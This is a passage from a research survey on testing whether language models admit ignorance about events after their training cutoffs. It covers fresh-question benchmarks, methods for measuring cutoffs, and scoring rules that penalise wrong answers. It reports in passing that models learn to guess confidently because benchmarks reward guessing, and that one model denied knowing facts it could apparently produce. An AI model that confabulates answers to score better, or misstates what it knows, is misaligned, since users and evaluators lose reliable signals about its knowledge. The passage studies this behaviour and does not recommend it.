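Li and colleagues attribute the high scores to long-running stories, such as an election that had been in the news for months. Glockner and colleagues found evidence of another cause. Their benchmark, NeoQA, consists of news events that GPT-4o invented, so no model can have learned about them. They gave GPT-4 Turbo some of the questions with four options and no articles. It scored 24.4 per cent, no better than chance, on questions about the time between two events, but 53.6 per cent on questions that combined facts about an invented person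 or organisation. Glockner and colleagues saw no obvious clues in the wording and suspect that a model can pick up patterns in text that a similar model wrote. If so, part of GPT-4o's 60 per cent on OKBench may come from the way GPT-4.1 writes options.

### Filtering out bad questions

OKBench passes each question back to GPT-4.1 with a list of requirements. The question must not mention "the article", and it must give clear dates, name people and organisations, and identify any event it refers to. The program deletes every question that fails. But the requirements don't include that the answer be new, so the question about the Pope's lung could pass. The prompt also leaves out the article, so the model can't check the answer against it. It is unclear how many questions the filter removes, because Li and colleagues give the same figure, 2,350, for the drafts of 22 March, the questions they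 checked and the finished set.

LiveNewsBench filters its questions twice, using GPT-5.1, the same model that wrote them. First, the model answers each question again from the same articles, and the question stays only if the new answer matches the original. Then the model checks the question against a reworded version of the original instructions. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for writing and checking because other models often failed to find the right answer and would have eliminated the hardest questions. The drawback is that GPT-5.1 may misread an article the same way both times.

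The instructions for LiveNewsBench exclude questions that a model could answer using knowledge from before the first months of 2025, but the test questions concern events in November and December of that year. A question about a detail that was already public that summer could therefore pass, even though a model trained up to August might know the answer.

### What human checkers found

Four doctoral students reviewed 200 questions that OKBench had generated on 16 July 2025. They passed 92 per cent for clarity alone, but only 66 per cent when the answer also had to be new.

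The reviewers also differed widely on what counts as new. One rejected 4 of 60 questions for not being new and another rejected 26 of 60, though most of their questions were different. One reviewer raised the case of a bill introduced in May whose details the newspapers report only when it comes to a vote in July. In a closed-book test, whether a question about those details is new depends on when the model's training data ends. The bill's text was public in May, so the question is new to a model trained up to April but perhaps not to one trained up to June.

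In a separate check, four people answered 25 questions each from memory and then again after reading the articles. They got 10 of the 100 right from memory and all 100 with the articles. Li and colleagues take the low first score as confirmation that prior knowledge isn't enough to answer the questions. But the form included the option "I do not know", and people probably chose it often, since random guessing would have produced about 25 correct answers. The models in the main experiment had no such option, which may largely explain why GPT-4o scored 60 per cent and people scored 10 per cent.

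One of the LiveNewsBench researchers reviewed questions that had passed both filters until 200 were accepted, rejecting about 15 per cent. A researcher from outside the project then reviewed 100 questions and rejected 19. The two agreed on 92 per cent. The remaining faults seem to make little difference to accuracy with search. When Zhang and colleagues tested six models on all 340 questions, including unchecked ones, their scores were within 5.1 percentage points of those on the verified 200.

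### A monthly set that reaches September 2026

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions on finance for every month from January 2023 to September 2026, half in Chinese and half in English. Each month, 100 questions come from market prices, 30 from economic statistics and 70 from analysts' reports. Software can recompute the answers to the numerical questions from the original data, so those answers don't depend on a model's reading of an article.

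FinCutBench assigns each fact to the month it became public, so September economic figures first published in October belong to the October set. This is the right rule for a test of missing knowledge, because a model can't learn a figure before it is published. The review criteria also require that the answer depend mainly on information new that month, which OKBench's filter doesn't check. Three reviewers, two of whom had worked at major financial institutions, examined 126 of the questions based on reports, and at least two of them approved each question.

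Going by the models' stated cutoffs, the set's 1,000 questions for May to September are fresh for GPT-6 Astra, and the 600 for July to September are fresh for Claude Fable 5.2. But the subject matter is narrow, and a model might abstain more readily on a share price than on a question about politics or sport.

### What each benchmark updates, and how often

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes KoLA, a broad test of world knowledge whose makers renew its data each "season". It also describes Daily Oracle, which draws on daily news but, unlike sets such as OKBench, asks models to predict events that haven't happened yet. The ideal reply to a forecasting question is a probability rather than "I don't know", even though nobody knows the answer yet.

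| Benchmark | What changes | How often | Who does the work | Questions per update | Can a model abstain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | Answers | Weekly by promise; about every eight days from early 2024 to May 2025 | People | 600, always the same | Yes, but without credit |
| RealTime QA | Questions | Weekly, until January 2024 | Journalists write, researchers extract | About 30 | Only in free text, without credit |
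| Daily Oracle | Questions | Daily | Software | About 17 | No separate option; true/false or multiple choice |
| OKBench | Questions | Whenever someone runs it | A model writes and filters; people checked samples | About 2,000 | Not in multiple choice; no credit in free text |
| LiveNewsBench | Questions | Quarterly by promise | A model writes and filters; a person checks part of the test set | 340 for testing, 200 of them verified | Yes; the judge labels it, but the paper reports only accuracy |
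| FinCutBench | New questions join the old ones | Monthly | Software and a model; experts checked a sample | 200 | Only in a supplementary version |

Few of these benchmarks directly measure abstention, because most of their makers were interested in accuracy. LiveNewsBench would be the easiest to adapt. Its model judge already sorts replies into correct, incorrect and "not attempted", so an experimenter could count abstentions from the same records. Adapting the multiple-choice sets would mean adding an "I don't know" option or removing the options, and rerunning the models.

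### Cost against errors

Automation makes questions cheap. GPT-4.1 wrote and filtered OKBench's 2,350 questions for $4.21, or less than a fifth of a cent each. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a LiveNewsBench release costs $700. It has more than 1,100 questions, including those for training and validation, so each costs roughly 60 cents. LiveNewsBench costs more because its process is longer and uses several articles for each question.

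Which errors matter depends on the purpose of the test. A test of search needs clear questions and a correct answer key, so Li, Xu and colleagues treat clarity as their main measure of quality and freshness as secondary. In a closed-book test of abstention, freshness matters more than the key. The model should abstain on any truly fresh question, so a mistake in the key hardly affects the result. But a question with an old answer can spoil the result even if the key is perfect, because the model may already know the answer.

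The students rejected about 24 per cent of OKBench's questions because the answers weren't new, which gives an idea of the size of this error. A model that could answer all of those questions correctly but none of the others, and that judged perfectly which were which, would answer 24 questions in every 100 and abstain on 76. An experimenter who assumed that the model couldn't answer any of them would record 24 failures to abstain, though the model had made no mistake. Recording correct answers separately would reveal the problem, although some correct answers are lucky guesses.

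### How many questions a comparison needs

A small set of questions can't reliably distinguish similar models. If a model abstains on a proportion *p* of *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95 per cent margin of error is about twice that. For an abstention rate of 50 per cent, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 questions and 5 points with 400.

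| Questions | Example | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | One day of Daily Oracle | ±24 |
| 30 | One week of RealTime QA | ±18 |
| 200 | One month of FinCutBench, or the verified part of LiveNewsBench | ±7 |
| 2,350 | OKBench, 22 March 2025 | ±2 |

Suppose one model abstains on 18 of the 30 questions in a week's quiz and another abstains on 21. Their abstention rates are 60 and 70 per cent, but chance could easily produce that difference. By the same formula, and treating the two results as independent, the difference would exceed the usual margin of error only with about 175 questions, or nearly six weeks of quizzes. Comparing the models question by question can reduce that number somewhat.

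OKBench's margin of error is larger than the table suggests, because the program writes five questions about each article and a model that knows the story may be able to answer several of them. If the five questions provided no more information than one, the set would amount to 470 questions and the margin would be between four and five points. Several outlets also cover the same event, which further reduces the independent evidence.

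Pooling several weeks or months of questions is a simple remedy. A model's parameters don't change after its release, so every question from after its cutoff remains new to that version.

### Why scores from different weeks don't compare

If a model abstains on 60 per cent of one week's questions and its successor abstains on 70 per cent of a later week's, the successor may not be any better at admitting ignorance, because the later questions may have been harder to guess. Glockner and colleagues make this objection to all benchmarks that replace their questions. FreshQA has less of this problem because its questions stay the same, although their answers change.

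FinCutBench reduces the variation by keeping the same mix of sources and subjects every month, but the difficulty still changes because markets are more predictable in some months than in others. Giving all the models the same questions is more reliable. Kasai and colleagues allowed for this with their rule for late submissions. Anyone can generate an OKBench set, and two sets from the same day may differ, so OKBench gives each set a signature that records the model that wrote it, the settings, the time and a random code. Li, Xu and colleagues ask users to cite the signature and share the questions.

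The same questions test models differently when their training cutoffs differ. An event in early July 2026 happened more than two months after GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff but only days or weeks after Claude Fable 5.2's. If GPT-6 Astra abstained more often, the longer gap might be the reason.

### When questions expire

Old questions expire as newer models train on later text, even if a benchmark keeps adding new ones. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes the same loss of value in forecasting sets. The stated cutoffs of four models show how quickly questions expire.

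| Questions about | GPT-5.4 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (January 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (April 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (OKBench) | Expired | Expired | Expired | Expired |
| November–December 2025 (LiveNewsBench) | Fresh | Expired | Expired | Expired |
| May 2026 (FinCutBench) | Fresh | Fresh | Fresh | Expired |
| August 2026 (FinCutBench) | Fresh | Fresh | Fresh | Fresh |

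"Expired" means only that a model may have learned the answer, since its knowledge of the last months before a cutoff is often thin.

Expired questions are still useful. Zhang and colleagues test on questions from the latest two months and use older ones for validation and training. In an abstention test, old questions can also serve as a comparison group, because they match the fresh ones in style and source but the model has had a chance to learn their answers. If it abstains equally often on both groups, it may simply be cautious about questions on the news.

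A benchmark can avoid expiring by asking about values that change faster than anyone can train a model. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed set of financial questions, such as one about the most recent trading day, and recomputes the answers every day with a stored program. Over three days, 70 per cent of the answers changed. No model can have been trained on yesterday's share price, so the questions stay fresh for every future closed-book model. But a model could learn to abstain from every question about a current price without checking whether it has the answer.

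NeoQA uses invented events instead, so the answers will never appear in a news report. Glockner and colleagues released the set in encrypted form to keep it out of training data. The invented names make it a weaker test of abstention, since a model may decline to answer just because the names are new to it. Real news often concerns familiar people and companies, so the model has to detect that it lacks a new fact about a subject its training data otherwise covers well.

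## Checking that the answer is really unknown to the model

The answer to a question about a recent event is unknown to a model only if the model never saw it in training and cannot work it out from what it did see. Experimenters can misjudge either condition, since training data may run later than they think and some answers are easy to guess. Both mistakes make a model look worse at admitting ignorance than it is, because answers it knew or sensibly inferred are counted as failures to abstain.

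### Why the stated cutoff is not enough

Developers state a cutoff to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable. They don't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). The date may apply only to the main body of training text. Developers then train the model further on data they may have collected later, such as users' preferences between answers. Some developers, such as Mistral, state no cutoff.

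Experimenters can instead measure the cutoff by asking the model about dated events and looking for the point where its accuracy drops sharply. Pęzik and colleagues built LLMLagBench for this purpose. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by topic. On average, ten outlets had covered each story they selected, so the stories were probably in the training data of any model trained on news from that period. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to draft 8,415 questions, of which 1,713 passed a manual check, or about seven for each week.

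Each tested model receives the same instruction to answer concisely, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. DeepSeek-V3 then compares the reply with the reference answer and gives it 0 for no overlap, 1 for a partial match or 2 for a full match. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.81 with one and 0.83 with the other.

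### How the algorithm finds the drop

In date order, the scores should be high up to the cutoff and close to zero after it. To locate the change, Pęzik and colleagues use PELT, an algorithm that Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011). PELT cuts a series into segments to minimize the sum of the misfit, which measures how far the scores lie from the average of their own segment, and a fixed penalty for every cut. Without the penalty, the best solution would put each score in its own segment, where the misfit is zero.

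For example, the ten scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 have an average of 1, and their squared distances from it add up to 8. A cut in the middle produces segments with averages of 1.8 and 0.2, and the squared distances from those averages add up to 1.6. With a penalty of 3 per cut, this cut lowers the total from 8 to 4.6. A second cut would add another 3 and remove at most 1.6, so PELT makes only one.

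PELT can find several drops without a preset number. How many it finds depends partly on the penalty, since a lower one produces more cuts. PELT also doesn't identify why the scores changed, since harder questions would produce a drop just as missing training data would.

### Three dates for the same model

Pęzik and colleagues compared their measured cutoffs with the developers' dates and with the dates the models gave when asked.

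| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Measured cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | Mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

All three models gave a training cutoff that was too early. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, which was almost three years off, perhaps because it had picked up the date from text about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose stated cutoff was that month. The cutoff a model gives is therefore no help in deciding which questions cover events after its training.

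For Grok-4, the measured and stated cutoffs match. Its average score was about 1.7 until November 2024 and then fell steeply. GPT-OSS-120B's average fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, most of a year before its stated cutoff. Because its average stayed above zero, the model may still know about some events from late 2023 and early 2024.

LLMLagBench estimates the earliest date at which a model's training data may have ended. That date is what someone needs to avoid relying on outdated knowledge, but an abstention test needs the latest date that the training data could cover. For example, a question about March 2024 falls after GPT-OSS-120B's measured cutoff but before its stated one, so we can't tell whether the model should abstain.

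### Models with two drops

Grok-4's two drops are six weeks apart and probably belong to one gradual decline. Claude Sonnet 4's drops are 22 months apart. It averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such models were trained in phases, with a main phase that ended in early 2023 and a later one that added a limited amount of newer text.

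Their own results cast some doubt on this explanation. Of the 35 models they tested, 13 have a drop in February 2023, and it would be odd if the nine developers of those models had all ended a phase of training in the same month. The questions may have become harder. On the LLMLagBench leaderboard, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 1.61 in February 2023 to 1.11 in March, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 1.71 to 1.11, though PELT found no cutoff there for either model. Or many developers may have used the same collection of web text, which thinned out at about that time.

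Whatever the cause, a model can answer some questions about events between its two drops in accuracy but not others. Those questions can't show whether it abstains when it should, so an abstention test should use only events after the last drop.

### Cutoffs that differ by source

Training text comes from many sources, and a single date can't describe them all. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Dated Data*, using open models whose training data they could search. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023, then measured how well each model predicted the text of each version. They took the month whose versions a model predicted best as its effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

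Some models, such as Pythia, matched expectations. Pythia's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and the model predicted the versions from that month best. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model predicted versions from mid-2019 best.

Cheng and colleagues found two reasons for the mismatch. New crawls of the web contain many old pages, and over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data came from before 2023. Developers' filters for removing duplicates also missed near-copies that differed in small details such as footnote numbers. The training data therefore contained many copies of a page's old versions and perhaps only one of the newest.

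The mixture of old and new copies in the training data affects changed-answer questions more than new-event questions. Suppose the head of a company changed in 2021. RedPajama's data contained the new name, but the old name may have appeared far more often, and the model might give it for that reason. Its reply would be out of date, but the question wouldn't be a known unknown. The mixture makes no difference for an event that happened after the data from every source ended.

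The method requires the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which many commercial developers don't provide. LLMLagBench needs only the model's replies, so it works on commercial models too.

### Declining to answer does not prove ignorance

Measuring a cutoff from a model's replies also has a weakness, because the model may decline to answer a question although it has the information. Paleka and colleagues describe a possible case. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023, in line with OpenAI's documentation, and denied knowing of any event from November 2023 onwards. Asked when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When the researchers added one sentence to the system prompt, saying that the model's knowledge cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November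 at a summit in San Francisco, a date that had become public only on 8 November.

GPT-4o may have seen some text from November and learned to decline questions about that month. But Paleka and colleagues caution that it may have guessed. In October, newspapers were already discussing a possible visit by Xi, and a model that knew the date of the summit could have picked a likely day. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

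Refusals can make a measured cutoff hard to interpret. LLMLagBench places GPT-4o's cutoff at the end of October 2023, the same month as its stated cutoff. GPT-4o declined 99 per cent of the questions about events after that, and the benchmark gives "I don't know" a score of zero. The score would drop in the same way whether the model had learned nothing about later events or OpenAI had trained it to decline questions about them. Pęzik and colleagues recognise this problem and record refusals alongside the scores.

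Fixed text in the prompt can also cause refusals. The standard prompt template for Llama models gives a cutoff of December 2023 directly above the current date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) varied the current date on ordinary benchmarks. For two Llama models, some dates lowered accuracy by ten points or more, and in those cases 11 to 52 per cent of the replies contained a refusal or questioned the date.

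Experimenters can check for hidden knowledge by asking the questions again, this time removing the "I don't know" option and requiring a best guess. If the model has such knowledge, its forced answers should be right more often than chance. If they aren't, the experimenters have much better grounds for calling the questions known unknowns.

### How far off a cutoff can be

More recent measurements indicate how large the errors are. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave 15 models only a month and asked which way an economic outcome had gone. The study repeated the question up to 20 times per month. Each model's measurement was the last month in which it tried to recall the outcome in more than a tenth of its replies. Seven of the models had both an official cutoff and a usable measurement.

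| Model | Measured cutoff compared with the stated one |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 (two models) | Seven to eight months earlier |
| GPT-5.5 | Six months earlier |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four months earlier |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Three months earlier |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Same month |
| GPT-5.4-mini | One month later |

Most stated cutoffs were thus safe to use for an abstention test, but there are exceptions, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. According to *Re-Search* (2026), DeepSeek's summary of its training content indicates a cutoff of about May 2025 for this model, while Jia measured July 2025. A question about an event in June 2025 might therefore seem to postdate the model's training when it doesn't.

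The measurements are uncertain. When Jia varied the randomness of the replies for three of the models, one model's measured cutoff moved by four months. He reported no cutoff for three small models. They gave an outcome for every month, past or future, but were right only about half the time, as expected from guessing between two directions. Because such models have no knowledge of the subject, their answers don't show a date when that knowledge ends.

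Jia also shows the effect of using one calendar cutoff date for every model. He asked models to date sets of economic figures. Among the sets from one model's apparent post-cutoff period, the model named the right year for 11 of the 16 it could date, or 69 per cent. But more than half of the months in that period fell before its measured cutoff. For the months after the measured cutoff, it was right in 3 of 8 cases.

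Some models' knowledge also tapers off much more gradually than others'. The LLMLagBench leaderboard gives these average scores, out of 2, for two models from November 2025.

| | Nov 2024 | Dec | Jan 2025 | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.57 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.61 | 1.50 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0 |

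PELT places Gemini 3 Pro's drop in December 2024, and the model showed no detectable knowledge of events from two months later. It places Claude Opus 4.5's last drop in January 2025, but the model still earned almost a quarter of the available points on questions about April events, and its stated cutoff is August 2025. An experimenter who relied on the measured cutoff alone would include several months of questions, some of which the model could answer.

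### Answers a model can guess

Even with the right cutoff, a model can correctly answer questions about events it has never read about. Zhang and colleagues tested nine models without search on the 200 verified LiveNewsBench questions about events in November and December 2025. Accuracy ranged from 3.5 per cent for the small Qwen3 8B to 21.5 per cent for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a stated cutoff of July 2025, got 13 per cent right.

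Zhang and colleagues read the leading models' correct answers and found that some came from reasoning. For example, many models correctly answered that the CIA was the American agency that struck a dock in Venezuela allegedly used by drug smugglers. Few agencies could have carried out such a strike, and the CIA has a long history of covert operations abroad, so a person who had missed the news might well have given the same answer.

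A model that knows more about the world therefore guesses better, so the chance of a correct guess depends on the model as well as the question. This makes abstention harder to score. "Probably the CIA, but I have no information about this event" is a better reply than "I don't know" because it is useful and honest about the uncertainty. If the model answers only "the CIA", it is right, but the reader can't tell that it is guessing.

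Questions with few possible answers are especially easy to guess. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of asking who won the US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula in September 2025. A model guessing at random would be right half the time, and one that knew the players' earlier results might do better. Asking for the exact score largely removes the problem, and the team accepted such a question about Andy Murray's match against Matteo Berrettini at the 2023 Australian Open.

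Scheduled events are another source of easy answers. The reviewers rejected questions about the dates of holidays such as Cinco de Mayo and the date of a film premiere. They accepted a question about the date Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive, because the company had not advertised the announcement in advance. For an abstention test, the schedule matters only if it was public before the model's training ended. The reviewers also rejected a question about the date of Queen Elizabeth II's funeral, which was public beforehand, but nobody could have known that date before she died.

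Some questions are easy because their answers haven't changed since the model was trained. Zhang and colleagues also tested seven of the nine models on FreshQA without search, and even on its fast-changing questions the models scored far higher than on LiveNewsBench. The table shows the scores for four of these models.

| Accuracy without search (per cent) | LiveNewsBench | FreshQA, fast-changing questions |
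|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 | 46.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 10.0 | 40.9 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to simpler questions and to answers that change slowly or predictably. A model that repeats the last answer it learned will be right whenever that answer still holds. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a set of dated facts about the American economy and found that last month's value pointed to the right option for 47 per cent of the numerical questions, and that the Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged in 78 per cent of months.

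A model judge can also mark wrong answers as correct. If asked when the boxer George Foreman died, a model might reply that he is still alive as of 2025. He died in March of that year, but Pęzik and colleagues warn that their judge could give such a plausible statement a high score. One model they examined, which rarely declined to answer, got full marks on 20 of 252 questions (8 per cent) about events after its cutoff, through a combination of guesses and judging errors. These didn't prevent PELT from finding the cutoff, but anyone testing abstention would need to explain each of the 20 answers.

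### Are later questions simply harder?

A drop in accuracy at the cutoff is good evidence of missing knowledge only if the questions before and after it are about equally difficult. When Glockner and colleagues saw GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fall on newer quizzes, they couldn't rule out that the quizzes had become harder. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation directly in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*.

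Researchers gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. 201 of the questions resolved before the earliest model cutoff and 276 after the latest. The models gave a probability for each event, and the researchers calculated the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent for something that then happens scores 0.09, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

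GPT-5.1's error jumped by about 0.13 at its own cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff around January 2025. If the cause were harder questions, every model's error should have risen on the same date. The clearest comparison is on questions from the last three months of 2024, which fall after GPT-5.1's cutoff and before DeepSeek-V3.2's. GPT-5.1's error on them was 0.204 and DeepSeek-V3.2's was 0.136. On questions that were new to both models, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21, so it isn't the better forecaster in general.

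Metaculus users' forecasts of the events provide another check. Li and colleagues used only forecasts made in the first two weeks after each question opened, to keep out hindsight.

| Average Brier score | Questions from before the models' cutoffs | Questions from after the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.232 | 0.243 |
| Models | 0.11 | 0.24 |

People found the two sets about equally hard, but the models' error more than doubled on the newer set. This and the jumps at different dates practically rule out difficulty as the main reason for the drop. The models did better on the older questions because they had learned the outcomes.

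The models kept some of this advantage even when Li and colleagues told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction closed 48 per cent of the gap between the two sets. An experimenter therefore can't make sure that an old question is unknown to a model by telling it to forget the answer.

The result also shows how models score when questions are unpredictable. After the cutoff, their average of 0.24 was barely better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50 per cent. But yes-or-no questions are poor for measuring abstention, since a model that knows nothing and guesses will still be right about half the time.

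### A workable procedure

An experimenter can take the later of the stated training-data cutoff and the last measured drop, then add a safety margin. Paleka and colleagues recommend a few months. Three months would cover the cases above in which a model's knowledge extended past its stated cutoff, by one month for GPT-5.4-mini and two for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With that margin, the test could use events from May 2025 onwards for Gemini 3 Pro and from December 2025 onwards for Claude Opus 4.5.

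Using only events after the model's release is safer still, because the model can't have learned about them unless its developer updates it under the same name or describes them in the system prompt. Counting from each model's stated cutoff, this excludes about three months of questions for Claude Opus 4.5 and ten months for Gemini 3 Pro.

The three-month margin leaves few usable questions for the newest models. For GPT-6 Astra, the margin after its stated cutoff ends with July 2026, so FinCutBench's questions for August and September qualify. Claude Fable 5.2 has a stated cutoff of June 2026, so it needs events from October or later, and FinCutBench has none.

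The questions should ask for something the model can't infer, such as an exact score, an unexpected date or the name of a person who wasn't previously in the news. Reviewers should check when the answer became public. For changed-answer questions, they should also confirm that the answer changed after the cutoff, because otherwise a model that repeats what it learned will be right without knowing anything new.

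Finally, the experimenter needs a chance baseline to compare with the model's forced guesses. With four equally plausible options, chance is 25 per cent. If a simple rule does better, such as repeating last month's figure, its score is the baseline. Free-text questions have no fixed rate of lucky guesses. The experimenter can estimate the rate by giving the same questions to a model with a much earlier cutoff, though a newer model will probably guess better, as the spread of scores on LiveNewsBench suggests.

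If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate of *c*, its accuracy when it must answer every question will be *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, so *k* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). A model that gets 40 per cent of four-option questions right probably knows about 20 per cent of the answers, and the set isn't fresh enough. The estimate is less certain for small sets. On 200 such questions, pure guessing will usually get between 19 and 31 per cent right, so a score of 31 per cent could come from guessing alone or from a model that knows 8 per cent of the answers.

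The experimenter can remove any question that a model repeatedly answers correctly when forced to guess. This removes questions whose answers the model knew or could easily infer. To compare several models fairly, the experimenter has to remove the question for all of them, since otherwise the models would be tested on different questions.

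## How abstention is scored and how often models abstain

A closed-book model's reply to a fresh question is correct, wrong or an abstention. Researchers summarise these replies in several ways, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two models. Under the most common measure, a model that gets three quarters of the questions wrong can score higher than one that usually says it doesn't know.

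### Five measures, two models

Suppose a model gets *N* questions, answers *C* correctly and *W* incorrectly, and abstains on *D* (for "declined"). On fresh questions, *W* includes outdated answers as well as confabulations. For example, suppose two models get the same 200 fresh questions. Model A gets 10 right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 150. Model B gets 30 right and 150 wrong, and abstains on 20.

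| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *C*/*N* | 5% | 15% |
| Abstention rate | *D*/*N* | 75% | 10% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | *C*/(*C* + *W*) | 20% | 17% |
| F-score | 2*C*/(2*N* − *D*) | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong share | *W*/(*W* + *D*) | 21% | 88% |

Model B has three times Model A's accuracy because it attempted 180 questions instead of 50, and some guesses succeed. Its individual answers were slightly less likely to be right than Model A's. The wrong share is the percentage of wrong answers among all replies that were either wrong or abstentions. Model B's wrong share was 88 per cent.

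The F-score is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, uses the F-score to balance overconfidence against over-abstention. Model B still scores well ahead in this example, because abstaining raises the F-score only a little compared with answering wrongly, which isn't enough to offset Model B's 20 extra correct guesses.

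### A penalty that makes abstaining pay

Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason why models still invent answers. Developers tune their models to do well on such benchmarks, and the models learn to guess rather than abstain. Abstention rates can differ widely even between two models from one developer. According to an OpenAI article with the same title as the paper, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent of SimpleQA questions and o4-mini on 1 per cent.

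A grader can remove the incentive by deducting points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying this by 1 − *t*, which is positive and so doesn't change the sign, gives *q*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *q*)*t* = *q* − *t*. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining if the model's chance of being right exceeds *t*, and a lower one if it is below *t*.

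| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A's total | Model B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0 | −7.5 |
| 50% | 1 | −30 | −120 |
| 90% | 9 | −350 | −1,320 |

Model B attempted 130 more questions than Model A and got 20 more right, which is about 15 per cent of its extra attempts. The two models therefore tie if the grader sets the threshold at about 15 per cent, meaning that an answer is worth giving only if it has at least that chance of being right. Model B scores higher only if the threshold is lower.

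The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so it would be low for a party game and high for a medicine dose. For questions that nobody can guess, the exact threshold hardly affects what the model should do. A model that hasn't learned of the actor Adan Canto's death has well under a 1 per cent chance of naming the date, so even a small penalty makes abstaining the better choice. With four equally plausible options, the penalty has to exceed a third of a point before abstaining is better.

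Pan, Xu and colleagues also list a "weighted score", which subtracts a fraction *p* of the attempt rate from accuracy. In the notation above it is *C*/*N* − *p*(*C* + *W*)/*N*. It produces the same rankings as the penalty rule with *t* = *p*, because it equals (1 − *p*) times the average score per question under that rule. With their choice of *p* = 0.2, an answer with a 21 per cent chance of being right therefore scores better on average than no answer.

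The penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining when unsure the best policy only for a model that can estimate how likely it is to be right. An overconfident model will keep answering and lose points. The experimenter should also state the penalty in the prompt, because otherwise the score will partly reflect the model's default level of caution.

### Why a test needs older questions too

A model that replies "I don't know" to everything would look perfect on a set of fresh questions, with an abstention rate of 100 per cent and no wrong answers. Its total under the penalty rule would be zero, which is higher than the totals of both Model A and Model B at a threshold of 50 per cent. Kalai and colleagues point out that such a model never makes an error but is useless.

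The problem becomes visible when the test also includes questions whose answers the models could have learned. Suppose the experimenter adds 200 questions about events from well before the training cutoff. Model A gets 130 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 40. Model B gets 150 right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 10.

| 200 fresh and 200 older questions | Model A | Model B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
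| Abstention recall | 75% | 10% | 100% |
| Abstention precision | 79% | 67% | 50% |
| Abstention rate on older questions | 20% | 5% | 100% |
| Total score at *t* = 50% | 70 | −10 | 0 |

Abstention recall is the share of "should abstain" questions on which the model abstained. Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were on those questions. Model A abstained 190 times, 150 of them on fresh questions, so its precision is 79 per cent. It now also has the highest total score.

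Precision depends heavily on the mix of older and newer questions. The model that always abstains would have a precision of 80 per cent with only 50 older questions, and 100 per cent with none. Recall and the abstention rate on older questions don't depend on the mix, so it is better to report those two.

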